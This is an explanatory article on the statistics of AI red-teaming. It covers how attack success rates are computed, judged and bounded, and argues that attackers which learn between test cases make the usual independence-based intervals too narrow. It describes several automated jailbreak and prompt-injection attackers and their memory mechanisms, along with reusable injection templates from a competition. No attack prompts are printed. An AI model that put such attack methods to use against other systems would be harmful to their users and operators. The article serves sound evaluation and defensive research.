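# What red-team results show when the attacker learns from one test case to the next

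## Red-team tests, success rates and the assumption of independence

Red-teaming is testing an AI system by attacking it. The testers, who may be people or other AI systems, try to make the target do something its developer has tried to prevent. Some attacks are jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a request it should refuse. Others are prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or file and an AI agent that reads it obeys them.

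Red-teaming began mostly as a search for examples. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how it has since become a source of numbers too. Testers run many attacks and publish the attack success rate, which readers use to judge how safe a model is. The usual calculation treats each test as independent evidence. That assumption is hard to defend when automated attackers reuse what worked on one test in the next, and when developers fix their systems against the same attacks that are later used to measure them.

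### What a test consists of

The target is the system under attack, which includes the model and its instructions, sampling settings and filters. Changing any of these creates a different target, against which attacks may succeed at a different rate. A test case is one goal in one setting, such as getting a coding agent to leak a password while it repairs a particular program. An attempt is one attack submitted to the target on one test case, and attackers usually get several attempts per case. A campaign is one run of an attacker over a set of test cases, from a fresh start to the end of its budget.

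A judge must then decide whether each attempt succeeded. The judge may be a person, a language model following written criteria, or a few lines of code that search the response for phrases of refusal. The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than anything else. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models, using the same 50 requests for each model. For one of the attacks, a judge that counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success found 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A language model that looked for specific and convincing answers found 4 (2.7%). When the team read 50 of the responses from one target, 31 merely restated the request. A confidence interval around either success rate would not account for the difference between the judges.

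### One name, three rates

Even with the judge fixed, "attack success rate" can mean several things. Success per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. Success per case is the share of test cases on which at least one attempt succeeds. Success within *k* attempts is the share of cases on which at least one of the first *k* attempts succeeds. It can be plotted as a curve against *k*, and success per case is its value when *k* equals the full attempt budget.

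Anthropic reported both per-attempt and per-case rates in its September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for the model Claude Fable 5.1. An automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's optional extra safeguards off, the attacker succeeded on 9.26% of attempts and on 31 of the 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, the same attacker succeeded on 2.68% of attempts and on 27 scenarios. Opus 5 looks more than three times as robust when measured per attempt, but the two models are close when measured per case.

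A published figure may also leave out the rate a reader wants. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts on which the model had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 is a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were more harmful than a refusal.

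The curve over *k* climbs quickly. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, then

$$P(\text{success within } k) = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392 attempts. An unskilled attacker can therefore succeed just by repeating the attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to the model Llama 2 with no attack applied. Their language-model judge found no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it found at least one success for 25 of the 50 requests.

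### What people conclude from the rates

The most modest conclusion from a red-team test is that the target has a weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues call red-teaming for this purpose an "existence proof", where the value lies in the example itself. A stronger claim is that a given attacker succeeds against a given target at a given rate, such as the 9.26% above.

People use success rates to compare systems. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, relayed figures showing that attackers succeeded on 0.2% of single attempts against Opus 5, compared with 0.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5%. People also compare rates for one system before and after a change to claim that a fix worked. Anthropic reported that new safeguards for a browser agent running on the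 older Claude Opus 4.5 cut the success rate of attacks the agent encountered from 7.6% to 1.4%.

Some writers also treat failed attacks as evidence that a system is safe. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on zero successes in 129 test scenarios. In another case, 6,000 attempts on an AI assistant had failed, but the software developer Willison (2026) would not conclude that the assistant was safe, since an attacker with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

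All of these claims except the existence claim generalize from the tests someone ran to tests nobody has run yet. People usually justify this with a confidence interval, and the usual interval assumes that test results are independent.

### Independence, identical distribution and conditional independence

Two results are independent when learning one doesn't change the probability of the other, so the chance that both occur is the product of their separate chances. Two results are identically distributed when they have the same probability of success. Results can have either property without the other. Getting heads on a coin toss and a six on a die roll are independent but have different probabilities. If two people read the same coin toss, their results are identically distributed but not independent, because they always agree.

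Red-team data often have a weaker property than full independence, called conditional independence, which means that attempts on a case are independent given that case's success rate. Suppose a campaign covers 100 cases. On 50 of them every attempt has a 20% chance of success, and on the other 50 no attempt ever works. If you pick a case at random without knowing its type, the first attempt has a 10% chance of success. If it succeeds, the case must be one of the first 50, so the next attempt has a 20% chance. Someone who already knew the case's type would learn nothing about the second attempt from the first. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on the randomness of jailbreak results, explicitly assumes conditional independence for repeated attempts on one request.

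The difference appears as the number of attempts, *k*, increases. With the pooled 10% rate, the formula above predicts that attacks will succeed on 65% of cases within ten attempts. The true figure in this example is 45%, because attacks never succeed on the hard half of the cases.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independent attempts at a common rate of 4.7% would reach 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The simplest explanation is that some cases are far harder than others. *Application*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes one standard model of this variation, in which the cases' success rates follow a beta distribution. After many attempts, the share of cases still unbroken then shrinks as a power of the number of attempts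 *k*, much more slowly than the exponential decline that a single common rate implies.

Even when the attacker doesn't learn, test cases may not be independent, because the way they were written can make them resemble each other. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the memory of AI agents, builds its cases from shared families of meaning, so it does not treat individual queries as independent samples.

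### Where the binomial interval uses independence

Let $X_i$ be 1 if test $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $\hat p$ be the average over $n$ tests. The variance of that average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j)\Big).$$

If the tests are independent, every covariance in the second sum is zero, and if they are also identically distributed, the first sum is $np(1-p)$. The variance of the success rate is then $p(1-p)/n$, which determines the width of the binomial interval. Many red-team papers use the Wilson interval. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, gives its endpoints as the two values of $p$ that solve $(\hat p-p)^2=z^2p(1-p)/n$, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. If the tests tend to succeed and fail together, the covariances are positive, the true variance is larger, and the interval is too narrow.

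*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of AI agents in healthcare, replayed the same 20 attack scenarios on five models and pooled the results into 100 trials, while noting that the pooled trials are not fully independent. If they were, a 20% success rate would have a Wilson interval of about 13% to 29%. But if all five models always gave way on the same scenarios, the 100 trials would hold only 20 separate results, and the interval would widen to roughly 8% to 42%. What statisticians call the effective number of tests, the number of independent tests that would give an equally precise estimate, is presumably somewhere between 20 and 100.

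Some papers flag the assumption of independence with a single word. For example, *SIR* (2026), which tests a self-improving attacker on 50 cases, labels its 95% Wilson intervals "nominal", meaning that they would have 95% coverage if their assumptions held.

### The upper bound when nothing succeeds

A campaign in which no attack succeeds, a clean result, still leaves room for a success rate above zero. With $n$ independent tests at a common rate $p$, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

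$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This approximation is called the "rule of three". Kaur calculates a bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, for 520 tests, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of runs of 520 tests. Lower rates remain quite possible. A target that fails once in a thousand tests would have a 59.4% chance of passing all 520.

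The exponent equals the number of tests only if the tests are independent. Suppose the 520 tests were 52 groups of ten near-copies, and the tests in each group always succeeded or failed together. The chance of a clean result would then be $(1-p)^{52}$, and the bound would rise to 5.6%.

Whether we count scenarios or attempts matters as much here as it did for the rates. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on withstood all ten attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent draws, attacks would succeed within ten attempts in at most 2.7% of such scenarios. Counting the 1,100 attempts instead gives a bound of 0.27% on the success rate of a single attempt, but this also assumes that the ten attempts on each scenario are independent.

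### Attackers that remember and defenders that have seen the tests

A learning attacker changes its behaviour on a test case according to what happened on earlier ones, so the results depend on each other. Suppose a developer runs such an attacker over 40 cases and keeps its own system frozen, so that any dependence comes from the attacker. The attacker fails on the first nine cases, finds a weakness on the tenth, and exploits it on 25 of the remaining 30. It succeeds on 26 of the 40 cases, but all 26 successes rest on one discovery. If the campaign were run again from the start with no memory of this one, the attacker might find the weakness on the second case, or never. Kaur would therefore count an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last, as having run one trial. *Cortex* applies the same rule to attacks that adapt over several passes.

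Suppose the attacker is a script with no memory that submits a fixed list of 500 attacks, each in a fresh session. On the first run, 60 succeed. The developer studies those 60, retrains the model until they all fail, and runs the list again. This time none of the 500 succeeds, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.6%. That bound is valid if the tests were chosen without regard to the target, or the target was built without regard to the tests, but here the developer trained the target to pass these tests. A developer who had blocked only those 60 attacks would get the same result as one who had fixed the underlying weakness. Anthropic gives a related warning that a model may withstand a fixed set of known attacks while new ones still succeed.

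An attacker that remembers earlier test cases mainly makes the interval around the success rate too narrow, and running more replicated campaigns would show how much the rate varies. A defence fitted to the tests lowers the estimate itself. If the developer reruns the same 500 attacks, it will keep getting a rate near zero, whatever the rate on fresh attacks. Both problems occur when a developer patches its system after each campaign and the same attacker returns with everything it learned.

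## How attackers carry lessons from one test case to the next

Attackers differ in what they keep when they finish one test case and start another. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, built a prompt-injection attacker called PIMiner that has several kinds of memory. A slightly extended version of their notation covers most automated attackers. Write the attack on attempt $j$ of case $i$ as

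$$a_{i,j}=A(x_i,\;H_{i,j},\;M_i,\;\theta_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the test case, $H_{i,j}$ is the record of earlier attempts on that case, $M_i$ is a store of notes from earlier cases, and $\theta_i$ is a set of numbers, such as the scores in a selection rule or the weights of the attacker's own model. If the target starts every case in a fresh session, an earlier case can affect a later one only through $M_i$, $\theta_i$, or the attacker's choice of $x_i$.

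| Where the memory sits | What passes from case $i$ to a later case $j$ | What a tester must reset to replicate the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (independent resampling) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Within one case | Nothing | Nothing, since the attacker drops its record after each case |
| A store of notes or skills | Text: past successes, reasons for failure, advice | The store, including notes from earlier campaigns |
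| A selection rule | Counts, average scores or the weights of a small scoring model | The rule's numbers |
| The attacker's model weights | A change in the weights after each result | The weights, to their values before the campaign |

### Memory that ends with the case

An attacker that resamples independently writes each attack without using the results of earlier ones. An attacker with memory inside one case revises its attack after reading the target's response, but discards the record when the case ends, so nothing it learned carries over to the next case. PAIR, a common baseline in this research, works this way.

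Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared these two designs at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*. The paper is mainly about GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, but this experiment used a different attacker whose weights stayed fixed. It tried to make a GPT-5-series target break an instruction from its developer or operator. In one arm, the attacker sent $N$ independent attacks per case. In the other, it sent $N$ attacks in sequence and saw the result of each before writing the next. With the same number of queries, the sequential attacker succeeded on a larger share of cases, and its lead grew as $N$ increased. The formula $1-(1-p)^k$ can't describe the sequential curve because the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next.

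### Stores of notes and skills

PIMiner adds two kinds of memory that last beyond a single case. If it fails ten times on case 1, for example, the system condenses those attempts, the target's responses and the attacker's own diagnosis into a short summary, which the attacker reads before starting case 2. After the last case in a dataset, a separate agent revises a library of strategies that carries over to the next campaign. The agent adds a strategy or widens the range of situations an existing one covers after a success, and narrows that range after repeated failures.

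Wang and colleagues tested what these memories contribute by removing them. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker's model, the full system's success rate within ten attempts, averaged over four targets, was 19.8 percentage points higher than when the system remembered only the current case. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 17.8 points. The library also helped attackers that had not written it. When the team gave it to PAIR running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of cases broken rose from 14% to 52%. Campaigns that share a library are therefore not independent, even if the testers use different attacker models.

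In Guo, Xie and colleagues' *RedCodeAgent* (2025), the attacker retrieves only the records of past successes that look relevant to the current case. It starts with an empty memory and works through 810 cases, 30 in each of 27 risk scenarios. After each success, it stores the case description, the steps it took and a short reflection. Before each new case, it looks up three stored successes, ranked by how similar their descriptions are to the new one, with a small penalty for long sequences of steps. A success may therefore influence a much later case without affecting the next one.

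With the cases in shuffled order, this attacker succeeded on 70.25% of them against one coding agent and 77.78% against another. Without memory, it succeeded on 61.23% and 68.02% in the same order, or 73 and 79 fewer cases. The paper's "Independent" mode stops notes from passing between risk scenarios, but the 30 cases within each scenario still share a memory. Because this mode and the shuffled one gave similar success rates, Guo and colleagues conclude that the order of the cases matters little. That may be true of the average rate, but the similarity doesn't show that the cases are independent, or how much the rate would vary across many different orders.

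The attacker in He, Mitra and colleagues' *ASPIRE* (2026) also writes its own test cases. It keeps a map of the routes outside text might take to reach the target's tools. In each of eight rounds, one component proposes up to eight tests of unexplored routes, and another proposes up to eight tests that repeat or extend promising ones. The attacker updates the map after every result, so a success leads to more tests like it.

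The success rate depends partly on how often the attacker returns to weaknesses it already knows. When He and colleagues kept only the component that follows up promising routes, 45.5% of tests succeeded, but the successes covered just 24 distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment. When they kept only the exploring component, 40.0% of tests succeeded, and the successes covered 81 combinations.

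ASPIRE also saves general advice on how to search from one run to the next, such as when to abandon a route that keeps failing. Saving this advice raised its average success rate by 6.9 points on one set of test environments and 7.1 on another. A second run is a replicated campaign only if the tester deletes the advice first.

### Selection rules that update after each result

Some attackers carry lessons forward in a network's weights instead of in text. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the reward for each choice. Before each of 10,000 attempts, the system draws 500 random combinations of a harmful request and known tactics from a public collection. A small network, with about 2,200 weights in its simplest version, scores them. The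 scores include some randomness, with more for combinations unlike those the network has learned from. An attacker model then writes an attack from the top-scoring combination, the target responds, a judge marks the result, and the network adjusts its weights.

Because the network gives similar scores to similar combinations, one success makes the attacker more likely to choose related ones. Zymet and colleagues prevented the attacker from reusing the exact combinations that had succeeded, so it had to generalize. Against Llama-3-70B, random selection succeeded on 8.8% of attempts, and a bandit tuned to exploit its successes succeeded on 45.0%. Since the bandit starts untrained, the 45.0% averages attempts from different stages of its learning, and the rate for its last thousand attempts could be quite different.

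An attacker can also learn before the reported test begins. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* notes that the bandit had 10,000 practice attempts before its evaluation on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. During the evaluation, it could make up to 150 attempts per request. A bandit trained against one model also worked against another without retraining.

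Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, used a simpler selection rule. Their attacker begins with 16 written procedures, called skills, for rewriting a harmful request. It tries them one at a time on each request until one works or it has made ten attempts. To choose the next skill $s$ for a request in risk category $r$, it looks for the highest value of

$$\bar z_{s,r}+0.45\sqrt{\frac{\log N_r}{n_{s,r}}},$$

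where $\bar z_{s,r}$ is the skill's average score from the judge in that category, $n_{s,r}$ is the number of times the attacker has used it there, and $N_r$ is the number of attempts with all skills in the category. Skills with no record in the category go first. The second term favours skills with a short record: after 40 attempts in a category, it adds 0.61 for a skill used twice and 0.27 for a skill used ten times. One request therefore passes to the next a new average and a new count for each skill it tried.

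Even this small amount of information helps. Across eight targets, attacks that followed the rule succeeded within ten attempts on an average of 72.0% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, another public set. Trying the same skills in random order would have succeeded on 63.9%.

### Skills chosen on the cases that measure them

JailbreakSkill's second stage raises a different statistical problem. An AI agent reads the failed attempts in each risk category, identifies what they have in common and writes a new skill. The system tries this skill on the same unsolved requests and keeps it if it solves at least one. Every request solved during this stage counts towards the final success rate. Against GPT-5.4, that rate rose from 13.9% of AdvBench requests (about 72) to 62.5% (325).

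The same requests are used first to select the skills and then to measure them, and a skill needs to solve only one request to enter the library. Suppose a new skill has no particular merit and works on any unsolved request 1% of the time. If the system tries it on 50 requests, it has about a 40% chance of solving at least one. The final rate counts every request that any attempt ever solved, even by luck, so it can rise during the second stage but never fall.

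The second stage also allows up to 20 more attempts per request. Four other attackers gained between 9 and 16 points on the same requests and target when allowed 30 attempts instead of 10, so some of JailbreakSkill's 48.6-point gain probably comes from the extra attempts.

Luck and extra attempts probably don't explain all of it, since several of the new skills also worked on fresh requests. Wen and colleagues took seven skills that had solved many requests in the second stage and gave each a single attempt on 55 requests from a third benchmark. The average success rate was 29.1% against the models for which the system had developed the skills, 35.3% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 20.3% against GLM 5.2. These requests weren't used to choose the skills, so the rates are free of the selection problem. But we still don't know what the 62.5% would have been on fresh requests. To find out, a tester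 could freeze the finished library and compare it with the original one on held-out requests, giving both the same number of attempts.

*RedEvoAgent* (2026) describes another attacker that writes its own skills, but this one decides whether to accept a new skill using only scores on a validation set, which is separate from the test set used to measure results. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee a good test result, because success on the validation cases can carry over less well to a broader range of cases.

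### Weights changed by training

GPT-Red carries lessons from one test case to the next through changes to its weights. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker together with a varied group of defending models. At each step, the training system picks a task, a defender and a place where the attacker may insert text. The attacker experiments on the defender, then submits one final attack. It earns a reward if the attack is valid and succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. Reinforcement learning then uses these rewards to adjust both models' weights before the next case.

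Training changes the defender as well, so a success rate from the middle of training is measured against a defender that is still changing. In Wallace and colleagues' training curves, the rate dips when the defender learns to resist one approach and recovers when the attacker finds another. OpenAI later used the finished attacker to help train GPT-5.6.

The attacker's weights stay fixed once training ends. If it then starts each test case in a fresh session, it can't carry lessons from one case to the next. The results still all depend on the same training run, and a second run might produce an attacker that behaves differently. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders.

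### GPT-Red's ten tasks

In one of OpenAI's evaluations, this trained attacker, GPT-Red, had ten held-out tasks, each of which was to make a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini leak private data. It worked on all ten in a single campaign, carried lessons between attempts and chose which task to attack next. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red three times from separate starts, and did the same with GPT-5.5, which had the same tools and freedom but no special training as an attacker.

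The published graph plots the number of successful injections against the amount of text the attacker had processed and written. Each line is the mean of three campaigns, and the shading shows their range. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 make similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalls while GPT-Red goes on to solve harder ones. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), also reports that GPT-Red succeeded on more tasks with less text.

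The ten results within a campaign depend on each other, so each attacker has three independent results, not thirty. The shading covers the range from the lowest to the highest of the three campaigns, which has only about a 75% chance of containing the true median, though it is easy to mistake for a 95% confidence interval. The chance is 75% because all three campaigns have a one-in-eight chance of falling above the median and the same chance of falling below it.

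The experiment doesn't measure how much the carried lessons helped, because both attackers had them. Measuring this would require another arm in which the attacker began each of the ten tasks with no memory of the others. The order in which an attacker chooses to do the tasks also affects its curve. If it leaves the hardest tasks until last, the curve will flatten even if the attacker is still learning.

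### People reuse what works too

Human red-teamers also learn from case to case. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded. Participants could switch between scenarios and models whenever they liked, so they could try a successful attack elsewhere.

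To find reused attacks, the organizers converted the text of successful attacks into numerical vectors and grouped those that were nearly the same. The most widely used template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The next four groups succeeded in eight, seven, five and three scenarios.

Each of the four most widely used templates came from a single participant, so most of the evidence is of individuals reusing their own lessons rather than participants pooling their discoveries. The fifth template came from nine people, who may have shared it or may all have known the technique already.

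Reuse also seems to have affected how quickly attacks succeeded. Successes against every model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, but for several models they grew faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may reflect the discovery and reuse of effective strategies. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, sharp rises in successes coincided with the appearance of templates that worked in many scenarios.

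### Why testers want attackers that learn

Testers give attackers memory because real attackers remember what worked before. NIST, the US standards agency, values red-teaming competitions as a way to assess systems under adversarial pressure, and such attackers are part of that pressure. Without memory, an attacker would have had to discover the competition's most successful template separately in each of 21 scenarios. It would probably have missed the template in some of them, making the target look safer than it was. Guo and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale when they switched off RedCodeAgent's memory.

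Memory also reduces the number of attempts and the cost of testing. JailbreakSkill's selection rule cut the average number of attempts per AdvBench request from 5.98 to 4.14. Wang and colleagues report that querying targets while PIMiner built its library cost about $20, not counting the subscription that ran the attacker. They estimate that training an attacker's weights can take 10,000 queries, which would cost more than $100 against a model such as GPT-5.

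An attacker in a test often learns under better conditions than a criminal would. GPT-Red sometimes saw everything the target did after an attack, and it often saw the probabilities the target had assigned to its words. Participants in the competition saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew the exact action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. An outsider who plants text on a web page may never learn whether an agent read it. A test that gives a learning attacker this much feedback can therefore overstate the risk from someone who gets none, although a test whose attacker doesn't remember earlier cases can understate the risk from a persistent one.

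## How many independent tests a learning attacker's campaign is worth

A learning attacker's success rate varies more from one campaign to the next than it would if the cases were independent. The effective number of tests measures how much precision is lost as a result. A campaign of 100 cases can be worth nearly 100 independent tests or little more than one, depending on why and how strongly its results are correlated.

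### Where the dependence comes from

Some of the dependence between results comes from the test cases, since cases written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Running the campaign again on the same cases doesn't remove this dependence, because the second run includes the same near-copies.

An attacker with memory adds to the problem because one discovery can work in many test cases that have little else in common, as the competition template did in 21 scenarios. Anthropic and Gray Swan partly limited this reuse in a later bug bounty, a contest with prizes for successful attacks. Each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, but could still try the same idea in the other ten scenarios.

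The order of testing matters when the attacker can learn from only some of the cases. Suppose one case in a campaign of 100 exposes a general weakness, and the attacker succeeds on 5% of the cases before it and 90% of the cases after it. If the revealing case comes first, the attacker succeeds on about 90 cases. If it comes last, the attacker succeeds on about 5. Shuffling the cases removes the bias of any particular order, but the success rate still varies between shuffles with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points.

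Testers can also distort a success rate by letting earlier results decide which cases to run or when to stop. Suppose independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success. A tester who stops at the first success and reports one success divided by the number of attempts will report 25.6% on average. A wider interval doesn't fix this, because the estimate is biased. An attacker like ASPIRE, which sends more tests to places where earlier ones succeeded, also raises its own success rate.

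### The design effect

Suppose every case has the same overall chance $p$ of success. The covariance of two results is the chance that both succeed, minus what that chance would be if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j)=P(X_i=1 \text{ and } X_j=1)-p^2 .$$

The intra-cluster correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single result. A cluster is a group of results that may depend on each other, such as the attempts on one scenario or the cases in one campaign. The correlation is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they always agree. In the earlier example, attacks had a 20% chance of success on half of the cases and no chance on the rest, so two attempts on the same case both succeed 2% of the time. Independent attempts would both succeed 1% of the time, so the covariance is 0.01 and $\rho$ is 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11.

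For $n$ tests in clusters of $m$, the variance of the success rate and the effective number of tests are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr],\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Statisticians call the factor $1+(m-1)\rho$ the design effect. In Kaur's example, prompts come in families of $m=25$ with a correlation of $\rho=0.1$ within each family. The design effect is then 3.4, so the benchmark gives as much information as a set of independent prompts about 29% of its size.

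Because the formula multiplies $\rho$ by the size of the cluster, even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a Gray Swan attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 computer-use scenarios. With the model's reasoning on and its extra safeguards off, 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be 0.14 points. Treating each scenario as one result gives a standard error of 0.54 points, as large as the rate itself. The correlation is only about 0.07, but with 200 attempts per scenario the design effect is about 15, so the 2,800 attempts are worth about 186 independent ones.

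The same problem probably affects the competition results. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% against agents that use tools, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow would require about 90,000 independent attempts. But the 464 participants averaged 585 attempts each across the whole competition, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. If any two attempts by the same person had a correlation of 0.01, an interval that accounted for clusters of 585 attempts would be about 2.6 times as wide.

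The beta-binomial model describes this kind of data directly. Each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, and the tests in the cluster succeed independently at that rate. The mean rate is $a/(a+b)$ and the correlation $\rho$ is $1/(a+b+1)$. Kaur recommends this model over putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the exact binomial formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. But a tester needs several clusters to estimate $\rho$, and if the whole campaign is one cluster, most testers have only one.

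### A campaign of 100 cases

Suppose a campaign covers 100 cases. With probability 0.3, the attacker finds a general weakness early on and succeeds on 90% of the cases. Otherwise it succeeds on 5%. The mean success rate is

$$0.3\times 0.90+0.7\times 0.05=30.5\%.$$

A tester who assumed independence would calculate a standard error of $\sqrt{0.305\times0.695/100}$, or 4.6 percentage points. But the success rate depends mostly on whether the attacker finds the weakness, which contributes a variance of $0.3\times0.7\times(0.90-0.05)^2=0.1517$. Random variation in individual cases adds only 0.0006. The true standard deviation between campaigns is the square root of the sum of these two variances, or 39 percentage points.

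The covariance of any two cases is also 0.1517, because only the shared discovery connects them. Dividing by $p(1-p)=0.2120$ gives $\rho=0.72$, and the design effect for 100 cases is about 72, so the campaign is worth 1.4 independent tests. Running 1,000 cases would barely change that figure, because the effective number of tests from one campaign can't exceed $1/\rho$.

The results of a single campaign would not reveal this spread, because the large variation is between campaigns that find the weakness and campaigns that don't. If the attacker finds the weakness and succeeds on 90 of the 100 cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 83% to 94%. If it doesn't and succeeds on 5, the interval runs from 2% to 11%. Neither interval contains the mean of 30.5%. Within either kind of campaign, the results look like 100 independent tosses of one biased coin. Splitting them in half wouldn't help, because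 the discovery affects both halves equally, so their success rates would agree.

If the discovery comes partway through, the record may show a jump from mostly failures to mostly successes. The tester can then see that the attacker learned something, but can't tell that 70% of such campaigns would end without the discovery.

### Is the campaign the unit of trial?

Kaur would count an adaptive campaign as one trial. In a July 2026 paper, Kaur argues that when each prompt depends on the last, the prompts are neither independent nor identically distributed, so counting them separately inflates the sample size by the length of the campaign. Kaur thinks this is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the paper's formulas in their own favour.

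The rule fits the example above, where 100 cases were worth 1.4 tests, but it fits less well when a discovery helps the attacker less. The table keeps the chance of a discovery at 30% and varies only how much a discovery helps.

| Success rate with the discovery | Success rate without it | Standard deviation between campaigns | Effective number of tests in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 39 points | 1.4 |
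| 50% | 20% | 14 points | 10 |
| 35% | 30% | 5.2 points | 81 |
| 30% | 30% | 4.6 points | 100 |

If lessons don't transfer at all, as in the bottom row, counting the campaign as one trial discards 99% of the evidence. But a tester with one campaign doesn't know which row applies, so Kaur's rule is a sensible default for an attacker that keeps notes or updates its weights between cases.

Testers can sometimes rule out transfer by design, for example by using an attacker such as PAIR, which starts every case afresh. If it makes 200 attempts on each of 40 unrelated cases, attempts on the same case depend on each other, but the cases are independent. The tester therefore has 40 independent results, far fewer than 8,000 but much better than one. Kaur's reporting template lists the prompt, the campaign and the replication as possible units of trial. For attackers like PAIR, it should also include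 the test case.

Part of the disagreement is also about what a campaign measures. In Kaur's calculations, a campaign either elicited harm or didn't, so each campaign supplies one result by definition. A success rate over 100 cases can provide more information, and $\rho$ determines how much more.

### Freezing the attacker

A tester can also let the attacker learn first and measure it afterwards. Once the learning phase ends, the tester freezes the attacker's memory, $M$, and runs it on fresh cases, each in a new session that can't add anything to the memory. If the fresh cases are unrelated to each other, their results are conditionally independent given $M$:

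$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n\mid M)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\mid M).$$

Each case now counts as a separate test, so the ordinary binomial interval is valid for this particular attacker's success rate. In the 100-case example, a test on 100 fresh cases would give a success rate of about 90%, with a standard error of 3 points, if the attacker had found the weakness, and about 5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points, if it hadn't. Both estimates are accurate, but neither shows what another learning phase would have produced.

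According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Gray Swan trains its coding attacker on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer models on the same 40. The result shows how well one trained attacker does on scenarios it has practised. It is weaker evidence of how the attacker would do on a scenario it had never seen.

The September card also shows how much the success rate can depend on the particular attacker. If all 8,000 attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning on were independent, the attacker's 2.68% success rate would have a 95% interval of 2.3% to 3.1%. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of the attacker for longer and on a wider range of attacks. It made the same number of attempts on the same scenarios and succeeded on 90.93% of them. Gray Swan deliberately changed the training, so the gap doesn't measure chance variation between repeated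 campaigns. But no interval calculated from the first attacker's results could have included the second attacker's success rate.

### How Gray Swan draws repeated attempts

Gray Swan also runs a prompt-injection benchmark, and Anthropic publishes the results as curves plotted against the number of attempts. The version in the Opus 5 system card has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public competition. The builders removed duplicates and kept attacks that had worked against several models. The benchmark replaced an older one, Agent Red Teaming, on which Claude models had scored near the maximum for several releases.

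This selection raises the success rate of a single attempt. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had each worked against at least one model in the competition and ran them against every model. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 0.5% for all attempts in the original competition. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 45% and 8.5%. The benchmark's single-attempt rate is therefore the rate for an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks.

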